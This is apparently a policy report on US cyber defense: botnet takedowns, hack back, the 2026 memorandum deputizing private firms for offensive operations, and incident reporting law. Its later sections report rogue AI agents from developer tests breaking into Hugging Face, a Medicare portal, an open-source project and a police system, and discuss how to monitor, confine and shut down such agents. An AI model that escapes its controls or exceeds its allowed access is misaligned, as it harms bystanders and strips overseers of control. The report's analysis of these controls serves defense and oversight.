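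- **Emotet.** Police in eight countries, helped by private researchers, took over this botnet's servers in January 2021 and had infected computers delete the malware that April. It was back by November, and Trickbot was helping to spread it.
- **The KV botnet.** In November 2024, eleven months after the FBI's cleanup, the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the hackers were rebuilding it from the same kinds of old routers.
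- **StealC.** Police seized servers belonging to this password-stealing service in June 2026 and had to dismantle another 102 in November.

In January 2024 the FBI cleaned hundreds of routers that Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence had been using. The unit was also breaking into routers of another make at the time, and in April 2026 the Justice Department announced a second cleanup, covering victims in more than 23 states.

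This list exaggerates the failure rate, because botnets make news when they come back but not when they stay down. The operation against PlugX was more likely to succeed from the start, since French police controlled the server that sent commands to the infected computers. Even a temporary takedown is useful. The one against Emotet gave victims about ten months of relief and forced its operators to rebuild. But seizing machines rarely ends a threat while the people behind it are free. A rogue AI agent would have no such people to rebuild it if every copy were deleted, but a single surviving copy might be able to rebuild on its own.

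### Are the reasons for a state monopoly good ones?

One reason to leave pursuit to the state is that victims may misidentify their attackers. A power company attacked through the KV botnet would have seen the traffic coming from a small business's router, and striking back would have hit that business. The government can combine reports from many victims with subpoenas and intelligence, so it should be wrong less often. But this is an argument against victims acting alone and in a hurry. It is weaker against companies like Sekoia and Microsoft, which understood the PlugX and Exchange attacks at least as well as most police forces did.

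Even a defender who has found the right machine may harm others, because attackers rent space on cloud computers shared with ordinary customers. Suppose that wiping a server would save a company $500,000 but carry a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 million of damage at a hospital. The expected harm is $1 million, twice the benefit, but a company that does not expect to pay for the damage will go ahead. The same kind of external cost leads owners to protect their own systems too little.

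The FBI can make the same mistake, and it has less to fear from a lawsuit because the hacking law exempts its lawful operations. Its main safeguards are testing and a judge's limits on what it may do, and a company could accept both. The concern would be at least as serious with a rogue AI agent, which has to run on other people's computers.

The risk of escalation seems the best reason to keep operations against foreign states in official hands. When the FBI moved against Flax Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group with a botnet of more than 200,000 devices, the hackers retaliated by flooding the FBI and its partners with traffic. According to Raghavan and colleagues, the hackers stopped once they realized whom they were attacking, a protection a company would not have. A company also cannot weigh an operation against a trade negotiation or a military crisis, or call the other government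 to explain. The escalation argument is weaker for operations against ordinary criminals, and weaker still for those against an AI agent that nobody sent, though the machines it runs on would be in some country.

**Due process.** A judge reviews the evidence before issuing a warrant to enter a computer. Civil suits offer a similar check, so due process requires a court but not necessarily the police. A state monopoly on pursuit doesn't guarantee due process either, because intelligence agencies and the military operate abroad without asking a judge.

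A victim who strikes back can disrupt another operation against the same attacker. In July 2022 the FBI secretly got into the network of the ransomware gang Hive. For months it passed decryption keys to victims, including more than 300 who were under attack at the time, before it seized the gang's servers in January 2023. A victim who had wiped those servers in the autumn would have cut off everyone else's supply of keys without any way of knowing it.

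Government agencies interfere with each other's operations too. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the US military had shut down an extremist web forum that the CIA and Saudi Arabia were using to gather intelligence. The CIA had objected. The operation also accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. The state's monopoly on pursuing attackers did not prevent this conflict, but the officials involved knew about it and could argue over it first, while a company would not have known whom to ask.

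### The case for hack back

These safeguards do little for a victim if the state doesn't pursue the attacker. Gootloader had been active since 2018, but police dismantled it only in November 2026. By then it had infected at least 25,000 computers and played a part in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, with losses of about $28.8 million. Stener, in *Delegating Hacking Back*, calls law enforcement under-resourced and overburdened.

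Supporters of hack back argue that companies have skilled people who could act against attackers but aren't allowed to. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an email company that has mapped a gang's servers and found a flaw in the gang's ransomware that could release decryption keys to the victims. The company's employees could go to prison for using the flaw. Aspen Digital adds that the threat of retaliation might deter some attackers, who now risk little when they break into a company.

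The deterrence argument is doubtful because a gang that loses a rented server can rent another. The operators of Trickbot and Emotet rebuilt after losing far more than a single victim could have taken from them. Retaliation would also do little to get an owner's service running again. If Colonial Pipeline had broken into DarkSide's computers, it still would not have known whether the malware had reached its pipeline controls.

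The complaint that the state is too slow is only partly right. The FBI spent much of the time in its operations letting owners act first, testing commands and getting other countries to agree. A company that skipped these steps would be faster because it was taking risks with other people's computers. During an attack, when minutes matter, a company can already disconnect the intruder from its own network.

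The complaint about numbers is harder to answer, because the state cannot pursue every gang and does not have to be the only one with good hackers. But legalizing hack back would mostly help large companies with their own security teams. Those companies would go after the gangs that attacked them, and a small town's waterworks would still depend on the police.

Congress has twice declined to pass the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have given companies a legal defense against criminal charges for certain kinds of hacking back. Stener says this was because of concerns about attribution, foreign policy and immunity. She proposes instead that the government use security-cleared contractors to act on its behalf, and the August 2026 memorandum creates a program of roughly this kind.

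## What changes when the state hires companies to pursue attackers?

On August 12, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that allows vetted American companies to break into foreign criminals' computers on the government's behalf. A company can propose the target and do the hacking, which shifts much of the initiative from the state to companies, but a federal official has to approve the operation in writing first.

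### From the March strategy to the August memorandum

Officials and companies had discussed the idea for some time. After thirty experts met at Dartmouth College in October 2025, DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus wrote in *From Chaos to Capability* that the government wanted companies' help in cyberspace but had no coherent public framework for it. That December, Insurance Journal reported in *Trump Administration Turning to Private Firms in Cyber Offensive* (2025) that the administration planned to enlist companies, which at the time had no legal basis for running their own offensive operations.

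Trump's *Cyber Strategy for America*, from March 2026, promised to "unleash the private sector" through incentives to identify and disrupt adversaries' networks, according to Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program*. It was unclear what this meant, but Defense One's *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive cyber program* (2026) reports that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross soon denied he was talking about companies in "a cyber offensive campaign". He described companies sharing information and capabilities so that the government could respond. The law firm WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) also found no support in the strategy for companies acting alone, and noted that officials had played down talk of "cyber letters of marque".

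A letter of marque licensed a private shipowner to attack enemy ships and capture their goods. The Constitution lets Congress grant such licenses, and in August 2025 Representative David Schweikert introduced the Scam Farms Marque and Reprisal Authorization Act to revive them against cybercriminals. A license holder would have more freedom than a contractor, who needs approval for each target. Congress had already declined to pass a legal defense for hacking back, and Trump chose contracts over both that defense and the licenses.

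### How an operation gets approved

The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts the program under the National Coordination Center, part of the federal Homeland Security Task Force. Two executive directors oversee it, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security. To take part, a company must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the departments, which may also require a bond of at least $1 million. The company forfeits the bond if it breaks the contract.

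Companies can carry out two kinds of operation. In a cyber surveillance operation, they collect information by entering a computer without its owner's permission, and try not to be detected. In a cyber effects operation, they manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data. American hacking law forbids private companies to do either on their own behalf.

The directors have to coordinate before either approves anything. It is unclear whether one director's approval is enough. One clause lets each director approve operations by their own department's personnel, but another requires "the Program Executive Directors" to review every proposal and approve it in writing.

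Neither director may approve an operation with "critical outcomes", meaning one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. In *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, Cooper and Chertoff (2026) point out that the memorandum does not settle whether anyone more senior could approve such an operation. A lot of harm falls below this limit. In *Expanding Cyber Capabilities Against Transnational Crime*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law asks how officials will weigh lost data, long outages and damage to cloud services that bystanders share. An operation with a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 million of damage at a hospital's billing office would not be "likely" to injure anyone, so the directors could approve it.

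Suppose a ransomware group gets into a power company's office network. The company's security contractor, which has also joined the federal program, finds that the group has copied customer files to a rented server abroad.

| Step | Who decides | By what right |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnecting infected machines and tracing the files | The power company, with its contractor | Ownership |
| Letting the contractor use the evidence for a proposal | The power company | A commercial agreement, which the contractor must disclose to the center |
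| Proposing to enter the server | The contractor | No special right, since it is only a proposal |
| Checking that the group is a permitted target and that no agency is already working on it | Federal agencies | Public authority |
| Approving the entry | One or both executive directors | Public authority |
| Entering the server and reading its files | The contractor, under federal supervision | The written approval |
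| Deleting the files or disabling the server | The contractor, if a director has approved this too | The written approval |

Until the government reviews the proposal and a director approves it, the contractor has no public authority and may do only what any security company may do. The review could prevent the kind of accident that a victim might have caused by wiping the Hive gang's servers in 2022.

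If the contractor discovers that the server is in Ohio, it has to stop, limit what it keeps about people who are not targets, and notify the center, which notifies the Justice Department. It is less clear what happens if the contractor finds a second foreign server not listed in the approval. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law notes that federal policy restricts how far contractors may perform inherently governmental functions, and asks how much discretion they will have once an operation begins.

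The contractor might also find a plan for an attack the next day on a small town's waterworks. It would have to report this immediately, so the waterworks could benefit from an operation that another company's contractor proposed. But the memorandum does not require anyone to warn the waterworks, and it gives CISA no role. The program's procedures could add a warning requirement and a role for CISA.

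Companies in the federal program act with the state's authority, so their operations are not "hack back" in the strict sense, although Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) uses that familiar name. Cooper and Chertoff expect the participants to be mostly defense and intelligence contractors and small specialist hacking firms. Infrastructure companies might only supply information about who attacked them. In that case, a power company's employees would do the same work as before, but their evidence could lead to an attack on someone else's computer.

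### What has happened since August?

Trump gave the program's directors 60 days, until October 11, 2026, to establish operating procedures. *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on October 15 that the administration was still preparing the program and moving to fill its leading posts. It had not decided how to pay or protect companies. Since the directors were supposed to establish the procedures, the deadline probably passed with no procedures in place.

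Operations may go ahead only if they comply with the procedures. As of early December, there seem to be no later public reports of finished guidance, participating companies or operations. This is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because a classified annex governs much of the process. The directors must send the White House a first report by February 8, 2027, but the memorandum does not require them to publish it.

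The program rests on a presidential memorandum, but Congress still has a role because the program depends on available funds and only a law can change the hacking statute. In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Nikita Shah and Emily Harding of the think tank CSIS recommend that Congress give participating companies blanket legal protection at first and reconsider it after a year. They also want the White House to settle which congressional committees oversee the program. The homeland security, judiciary and intelligence committees all have a claim to oversight, so each could leave the hard questions to the others.

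### Would it stop more attackers?

The administration mainly argues that the government needs help handling the amount of crime. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) puts consumers' reported losses at more than $20.8 billion in 2025. Its examples include ransomware, but also financial fraud, impersonation scams and sextortion, so the figure is a poor measure of attacks on infrastructure. The memorandum itself mentions critical infrastructure only in the duty to report an imminent attack.

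Shah and Harding think companies could add speed and scale, especially against ransomware groups, high-volume fraud and scam compounds in Asia. They say some large companies have intelligence capabilities close to a state's, and that private firms have long supplied the government with tools and access for offensive operations. They suggest starting with a pilot program, such as seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. That seems sensible, since seizing a wallet is less likely to damage a bystander's computer than wiping a server.

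Microsoft has to persuade a judge before it can disrupt a botnet, and Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* doubts that judges have the speed and technical expertise needed to approve operations. Under the new program, an official's approval might be enough when the target is abroad, though Cooper and Chertoff consider it unsettled when a judge would still have to agree.

However, adding companies does not increase the number of people who can approve proposals. If each review takes two hours, a director who did nothing else could review about 20 proposals a week. If both directors have to review every proposal, the whole program is limited to about 20 a week, however many companies join. Other agencies also have to be consulted. In 2018 the first Trump administration abolished an earlier interagency review of cyber operations so that military commanders could act more freely, and Cooper and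 Chertoff think the new process could bring back a slower pace.

The center is supposed to automate parts of the work where appropriate, and good templates would help. But speeding up the review is risky because an overloaded director would have to rely on the company's account of the target, and the company wants the operation to go ahead.

A company that earns money from operations has a reason to find more targets and to sound confident about them. The memorandum doesn't specify who pays. Cooper and Chertoff expect the government to pay in some form, because federal law generally prohibits agencies from accepting voluntary services. The commercial agreements could also let a bank or a power company pay a participant to propose operations against whoever attacked it. The program would then tend to pursue those who attack paying customers, much as legalized hack back would.

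State and local agencies can also make agreements with participating companies, which lets a city waterworks take part. A private waterworks without a security contractor has no similar option, though it can still call the FBI.

The bond is a weak check on these incentives because a company loses it for breaking the contract, not for harming a bystander while following an approved plan. Losing $1 million would also hurt a ten-person specialist firm much more than a large defense contractor. The yearly review may matter more, because a company that could lose all its future contracts has a stronger reason to be careful.

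### Wrong targets and retaliation

The program may target only a foreign group that commits cyber-enabled crime and is neither part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated" under its direction. Officials are to assume that a group is not state-run in this sense unless "clear intelligence" establishes that it is. A gang that takes occasional orders from an intelligence service, or pays it for protection, can therefore still be a target. CSIS overstates the exclusion when it describes the memorandum as forbidding operations against state-associated groups.

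Criminal gangs can have ties to a state. The US Treasury has said that Maksim Yakubets, the alleged leader of the Evil Corp gang, worked for the FSB, Russia's security service, while his organization stole for profit. Evil Corp would probably still qualify as a target for hired companies, since the FSB directed only some of its leader's work. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told Defense One that determining such relationships between gangs and governments is "often impossible".

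Daniel also saw an advantage in the ambiguity. If a company disrupts a known gang, Moscow can accept the damage or reveal its connection to the gang by objecting. This works only if the target is the gang. Daniel warned that the consequences could be much greater if the company hit Russian intelligence officers by mistake.

The presumption makes such mistakes more likely, because missing intelligence counts in favor of an operation. It also makes the program usable, since proving that a Russian gang has no state ties could take months, and the gang could move its servers in the meantime. A better rule might require stronger evidence for effects operations than for surveillance, because destroying a server does more damage than reading its files.

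Companies may also face retaliation. Chris Painter, a former State Department cyber coordinator, said they could "paint the target on themselves" if their role became public. Shah and Harding report that companies worry about their employees' safety, particularly if the program targets Mexican drug cartels. They want the Justice Department and the FBI to plan for protecting staff. The State Department's part in the review should reduce the diplomatic risk, but it will not prevent cartels from locating employees' homes.

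### Who pays when an approved operation goes wrong?

The program relies on the hacking law's exemption for lawfully authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies. According to Cooper and Chertoff, no court has directly decided whether the exemption covers companies that do such work for an agency. Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* (2026) interprets the program as offering immunity from federal prosecution, but the memorandum never uses the word "immunity". A careful company would want that protection written into its contract.

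The exemption leaves open whether contractors can be sued. If a contractor wipes a server that a German clinic was also using, the clinic might sue. American courts have shielded contractors from some claims over work the government ordered, but Cooper and Chertoff cite a recent Supreme Court decision involving the contractor Fluor that denies this protection for conduct the government did not specifically order or authorize. Crowell & Moring adds that criminal cases arising from an operation could force companies to reveal their tools and employees in court.

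Foreign law is harder to deal with, because an American official's approval does not bind a German prosecutor. In 2017 the U.S. Justice Department charged two FSB officers with directing criminal hackers who broke into Yahoo. Another country could similarly charge American contractors, and an employee who helped with an operation might have to avoid traveling there. Japan's law raises the same conflict with foreign law, but for police and soldiers rather than company employees.

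### AI agents as pursuers

Nothing in the memorandum prevents a company from using AI agents in an operation. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, an August 2026 article by a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects the administration to be open to it, partly because the Pentagon had already agreed with eight companies in May to make AI models and related capabilities available on its classified networks. The article warns that an agent that escapes control during an attack on a real target could do more harm than OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. It proposes eight minimum limits:

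- Companies test the AI system on realistic but isolated copies of networks.
- Senior officials certify that the system is fit for the program and tell Congress what they decided and why.
- Operators monitor it in real time.
- They are able to restrict it or shut it down, and have training in how to do so.
- The system keeps detailed records that nobody can alter unnoticed.
- It may attack only targets where the benefit clearly outweighs the added risk.
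- Companies face stronger penalties for breaches and negligence when they use AI.
- They report more fully when an operation exceeds its limits, and the center passes those reports to Congress.

These limits address a weakness in the approval process. A director can approve a human team's steps in advance, but an agent chooses its steps as it goes. The duty to stop also begins only when the company discovers a problem. If an agent acts every two seconds and its operators need ten minutes to notice that it has strayed, it will have taken 300 more actions by then. Cooper and Chertoff warn that an agent that bypasses its limits is by definition outside government supervision, so the company could lose its legal protection when it most needs it.

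Fixed limits outside the agent's control, such as a network filter that lets it reach only the approved server, would help more than monitoring and shutdown, which depend on people noticing the problem. If the agent found a way into a second server, the filter would block the connection even if nobody had noticed. The filter could not prevent damage to a bystander who shared the approved server, so operators would still have to check who else was using it.

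### Could a rogue AI agent be a target?

The program covers foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime, and a rogue AI agent does not obviously belong to one. The following interpretation of the memorandum's text is unofficial.

| Origin of the agent | Does it fit the definition? |
|---|---|
| A criminal gang abroad lost control of it during an attack | Probably: the gang is a foreign group committing cyber-enabled crime |
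| It escaped from a foreign company's test | Doubtful: the company is foreign but may have committed no crime |
| It escaped from an American company's test | Probably not: no foreign group is involved |
| Nobody knows | Unclear |

Calling many copies of an agent a "group" stretches the word, and software cannot be charged with a crime. The situation in the last row may be the most common in the first hours of an attack. The memorandum sets a default assumption for when officials do not know whether a foreign group works for a state. It does not direct them to assume that an unknown attacker is foreign or that people are behind it. A contractor might propose an operation against what looks like a foreign gang, discover halfway through that it is fighting an escaped American model, and then presumably have to stop and ask whether it could continue.

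Trump could close part of this gap by adding autonomous AI systems to the definition. The government may also be able to hire companies under other powers, since the memorandum leaves agencies' existing authority intact. But the location of the machines would still matter. If an agent had 500 copies running, 200 of them on computers in the United States, a company would have to stop as soon as it found that it had entered one of those 200 computers by mistake. The FBI could ask a judge for a warrant to clean the American computers, as it has done with botnets. The company and the FBI would have to act at nearly the same time, or the surviving copies could spread again.

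## How does an incident pass from an owner to the state?

The FBI, or a company the government hires, can pursue an attacker only after someone, often the victim, has reported the attack. The owner has the records that show how the intruder got in, while the government has reports from other victims, intelligence from abroad and the power to seek a warrant.

An incident passes from an owner to the state only when the state takes the lead in handling it. An owner can share information without giving up control. Colonial Pipeline, for example, called the FBI on the first morning of its incident but still ran its own recovery.

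### Who tells whom?

Much of what owners share is technical details that security staff call indicators, such as the address of a server that sent malware or a description of a new way to steal passwords. Another company can load these indicators into its filters and check whether the same attacker has been on its network.

Many owners send indicators to an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), usually a nonprofit that serves the companies of one sector. Its analysts compare members' reports and warn other members, normally without naming the victim. New ISACs still form as industries grow. The space industry's ISAC dates from 2019, its board chair told a House subcommittee (Visner, 2026).

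ISACs also pass on news from the government. On July 14, 2026, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a Treasury-managed clearinghouse for software flaws. Two days later WaterISAC, the water sector's center, published a summary titled *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

Computers can also exchange indicators directly through Automated Indicator Sharing, a free service that CISA has run since 2016. Each participant connects a server that sends and receives indicators without anyone having to read them first. Some of the indicators come from secret operations but are themselves unclassified.

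An employee needs a security clearance to see classified warnings. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), an audit by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, counted 1,991 active private-sector clearances in 2024. That averages about 124 for each of the 16 sectors, so most small owners probably have nobody who can read these warnings.

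### Protection for companies that share

Companies have reasons not to disclose incidents. *Critical Infrastructure Public-Private Partnerships*, Grant's study of Australia, lists bad publicity, lawsuits and competitors who might take advantage. Companies in the same industry may also worry that exchanging information will look like collusion.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 addresses these fears. It protects companies from liability for sharing threat information and from antitrust claims over that sharing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The shared information is also exempt from federal and state disclosure laws. In return, companies must remove personal details from it. The protection doesn't extend to the breach itself, so customers whose data the attacker stole may still have a legal claim.

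Congress wrote the act to last ten years and has struggled to renew it:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | The act expired as a government shutdown began |
| November 2025 | Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 |
| End of January 2026 | It expired again, for a few days |
| February 2026 | Congress extended it to September 30, 2026 |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moved the date to December 11, 2026 |

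The long-term renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is stuck in the Senate. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists on adding a provision about speech. Business groups hope to bypass the dispute by adding a ten-year renewal to the annual defense bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026).

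No count of what companies shared during the two lapses seems to be public, so it is hard to say how much harm the lapses did or how much the protections matter. The Congressional Research Service expected companies to become less willing to share, and American Banker's *US cybersecurity progress is 'slipping,' report warns* noted that banks had lost their antitrust protection. CISA's automated service did not depend on the act, and the agency told auditors it had no immediate plans to end the service.

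The act also doesn't specifically address AI. Its definition of an indicator refers to "malicious reconnaissance", which fits a gang scanning a power company better than an AI agent doing the same scanning when nobody sent it. A victim could probably share the technical traces anyway, but it is less clear whether an AI developer could warn others about its own escaped model. Michaels, Egan and Daniel, in *America's AI cyber defense gap needs Congress to act*, want AI companies included in the sharing arrangements because their models can find software flaws on a large scale.

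### When does an owner have to report?

Sharing under the 2015 act is voluntary. In 2022 Congress added a duty to report through the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). Covered owners will have to tell CISA about a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours of paying.

The reporting duty has not started, because CISA must first finish the rule that defines who and what it covers. The agency proposed a version in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still under review on November 10. Until the rule takes effect, reporting to CISA is voluntary for most owners, though some, such as pipeline companies, have duties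 under their own sector's rules.

The European Union's NIS2 directive asks for a first report sooner:

| | CIRCIA | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when the owner | Reasonably believes that an incident happened | Becomes aware of a significant incident |
| Early warning | None | 24 hours |
| Main report | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Later reports | Updates when there is important new information | Final report within a month of the main one |
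| Ransom payment | 24 hours after paying | No separate deadline |

In the European early warning, the owner only has to state whether it suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The authority should then respond within 24 hours if possible, with advice if the owner asks for it. This design is better for an attack in progress, because an owner can answer those two questions on the first day but can rarely explain by then how the intruder got in.

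American owners complain more about the number of reports than about their timing. Industry representatives described redundant work from overlapping rules in GAO's *Cybersecurity Regulations* (2026), and in July 2026 GAO found that federal agencies had made limited progress in aligning their requirements. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CIRCIA to the existing rules. If it doesn't fit, the staff responsible for containing an intruder will have to spend part of the first three days on reporting.

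### Fifteen months without a council

Officials and owners also need to talk before an incident. From 2006 they did so in the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). American law normally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public, but DHS (2006) exempted CIPAC on the grounds that an enemy could use what owners said about their weak points.

DHS abolished CIPAC in March 2025. Owners felt blindsided, and many lost access to intelligence and support they relied on, according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, followed on July 1, 2026, and is managed by CISA. ExecutiveGov reports that it is initially authorized for two years.

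ANCHOR-CI is exempt from the public-meetings law, as CIPAC was, although CyberScoop called the exemption a key difference. A more important change, identified in a later CyberScoop opinion piece, is that ANCHOR-CI adds cross-sector and regional councils to CIPAC's sector-by-sector structure. This suits planning for an attack on a power company that also stops a city's water pumps. Officials and owners who have planned together are more likely to know whom to call during an attack, although neither body was meant to run the response.

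### Does sharing work?

The best figures are for CISA's automated service, and they are mostly discouraging:

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 304 | 135 | 88 | 105 |
| Indicators shared | 12.0 million | 0.8 million | 1.1 million | 10.3 million |

The number of indicators fell mostly because one federal agency stopped sharing them over what The Record describes as unspecified security concerns. One cybersecurity company that joined in March 2024 accounted for most of the recovery, supplying 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal collection. Without that company, the 2024 total would have been roughly 2 million.

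The number of indicators is a poor measure of usefulness. A server's address is of little use once the attacker has rented another server, and a million old addresses may help less than one timely phone call. In 2022 DHS OIG found limited progress in improving the quality of the information. Participants interviewed for the 2025 audit called the service useful and effective, but only 10 of the 135 the auditors approached had responded, and none of the 10 were federal agencies. Participants who had stopped paying attention to the service were presumably less likely to respond.

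Other audits mainly check whether agencies follow the law. DOE OIG's *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary to Implement the Cybersecurity Information* (2026) was favorable, and the Homeland Security auditors also found that CISA had met the act's requirements, although two-thirds of its participants left.

These figures don't cover ISACs, phone calls or private exchanges between security companies, which may work much better. Microsoft's warning about Exchange and Sekoia's work on PlugX both led to large cleanups, and neither company needed an automated feed to report its findings to the authorities. The Congressional Research Service describes assessments of the wider partnerships as mixed, since some programs attracted little interest while others helped build active communities.

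The government also needs staff to read the reports owners send. CISA lost roughly 1,000 people in 2025, about a third of its staff. In September 2026 it was preparing to hire about 250 people to rebuild core teams, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). Those hires would replace about a quarter of the people who left, and CIRCIA is due to increase the number of reports shortly afterward.

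### What is over before a report is due?

Security companies measure how fast intruders move in the cases they handle. CrowdStrike's 2026 threat report gives the "breakout time", the time a criminal intruder takes to get from the first machine to a second. Palo Alto Networks' 2025 incident report gives the time until an intruder steals data. The table compares these times with the legal deadlines, on the generous assumption that the owner notices the break-in immediately.

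| Time after the break-in | What has happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 27 seconds | The fastest intruder of 2025 has reached a second machine |
| 29 minutes | The average intruder has reached a second machine |
| 1 hour | In about one in five data thefts, the intruder already has the data |
| 24 hours | The NIS2 early warning is due |
| About 2 days | In half of data thefts, the intruder has the data |
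| 72 hours | The main report is due under NIS2, and will be under CIRCIA |
| About 33 days | The NIS2 final report is due |

By the time a CIRCIA report is due, the average intruder has had about 149 times as long as it needed to reach a second machine. The gap is often wider, because the reporting period starts only when the owner notices the intrusion. The security firm Mandiant found that intruders in its 2024 cases had been inside for a median of 11 days before anyone detected them. Mandiant and the company that measured the intruders' speed both sell defenses against fast intruders, and their customers are not a random sample, but the gap is far too large for that to matter.

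A reporting deadline matters for companies that would otherwise tell nobody, but it would have changed little for Colonial Pipeline, which acted promptly when it was attacked. Under CIRCIA, Colonial's report would have been due around 5 a.m. on May 10, 2021, three days after an employee found the ransom note. By then the company had shut the pipeline, called the FBI and paid the ransom. The call, which no law required, came on the first morning and let the FBI warn other owners.

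A report filed at the 72-hour deadline comes too late to help contain the attack it describes. It is meant to protect later victims, which it can do only if the attacker moves slowly enough. Suppose a gang attacks 50 waterworks, one a day. If the first victim reports at the deadline and CISA warns the others immediately, 46 of them still have time to prepare. If an AI agent attacks all 50 in the same hour, the report protects none of them. Only automatic information sharing or hardening done beforehand could protect them.

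### When does the lead change hands?

Grant concluded that there is no single identifiable point at which responsibility for a cyberattack moves from a company to the government. He writes that people expect the state to take over when deaths or major disruption are imminent, but that the mechanism for this is unclear. Several triggers are plausible, but each has a problem.

| Possible trigger | Argument for it | Problem |
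|---|---|---|
| Harm spreads beyond the owner's site | The public bears losses that the owner does not count | Officials may not know how to run the system |
| A foreign state is involved | Defense and diplomacy belong to the government | Identifying the attacker can take months |
| Someone has to act on other people's systems | The owner has no right to enter them | This transfers only part of the work |
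| The owner cannot or will not cope | Somebody has to protect the public | The owner may be the last to admit it |

If harm to the public were the trigger for a handover, the state would have taken over the Colonial Pipeline incident within hours. But only Colonial's staff knew how to restart the pipeline, so putting an official in charge would probably have slowed the recovery.

A foreign state's involvement is a good reason for the government to decide on any retaliation, but a poor signal for when to step in. A company attacked through the KV botnet, for example, could not have told at first that Chinese hackers were behind it. If attribution determined who led the response, nobody would know who was in charge during the most important hours.

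Australia wrote the fourth trigger into law, giving its government the power to step in when an owner is unwilling or unable to respond. Grant explains that owners dislike going further because a government that took sole responsibility would need access to all their systems, and the theft of millions of U.S. federal personnel records, discovered in 2015, gave companies reason to doubt that officials would keep their secrets safe.

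The need to act on someone else's systems is the clearest trigger, because it follows from existing law. A power company can disconnect its own server without asking anyone, but it needs the state to seize the attacker's. The company still leads the response on its own network, so the incident has two leaders. In the United States it can have four, because a directive President Obama issued in 2016 divides the lead of the federal response among the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence.

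The owner and the state agency can want opposite things. Suppose the FBI is watching an intruder in a hospital's network to find the server that controls the infected machines. The hospital wants to disconnect those machines and rebuild them, which would protect patients but warn the attacker and perhaps erase evidence. Unless a court orders otherwise, the hospital can generally go ahead because it owns the machines. That seems right when lives are at risk, even if the intruder goes on to attack ten other hospitals.

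A sensible arrangement would therefore divide the lead by task from the first report. The owner would decide what happens on its own systems, the state would decide what happens elsewhere, and the state would have the power to step in if an owner failed. Owners and officials would have to agree in advance on how long an owner should wait before destroying evidence and who can ask it to wait.

Someone has to notice when separate incidents belong together. If the same attacker enters 40 small utilities, each may see a minor problem that it can handle alone. Only an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) or an agency that receives most of the 40 reports, and has the staff to compare them, can tell that the state should already be acting.

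## Who stopped the AI agents that went rogue in 2026?

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, stopped rogue AI agents on its own network before it knew where they came from. In three other incidents that June and July, the agents also came from a developer or government institute that was training or testing them. No police force or intelligence agency is publicly known to have stopped any of the agents. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only state body that did stop some, and it was running those agents itself.

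| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | Open-source project | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the agent come from? | OpenAI's tests of hacking skills | An OpenAI training run | An AISI test, mainly of an Anthropic model | An Anthropic test |
| Who noticed? | Hugging Face by July 13, OpenAI on July 19 | OpenAI, by August 12 | A student, and AISI on July 28 | Anthropic, within about two months |
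| Who stopped it? | Hugging Face on its own systems, OpenAI at the source | Apparently nobody | The project's maintainer refused the code, and AISI ended the test | Apparently nobody, though the police system flagged the message as spam |
| Who heard about it, and when? | Law enforcement and the public, by July 16 | The Australian government, on September 10 | British authorities on July 28, GitHub by August 4 | The police after about two months, the public on October 9 |
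| What did the state do? | Received a report; Australia published advice | Investigated the flaw, set up a taskforce, planned a law | Ran the test and shut it down | Criticized the delay |

### The Hugging Face intrusion

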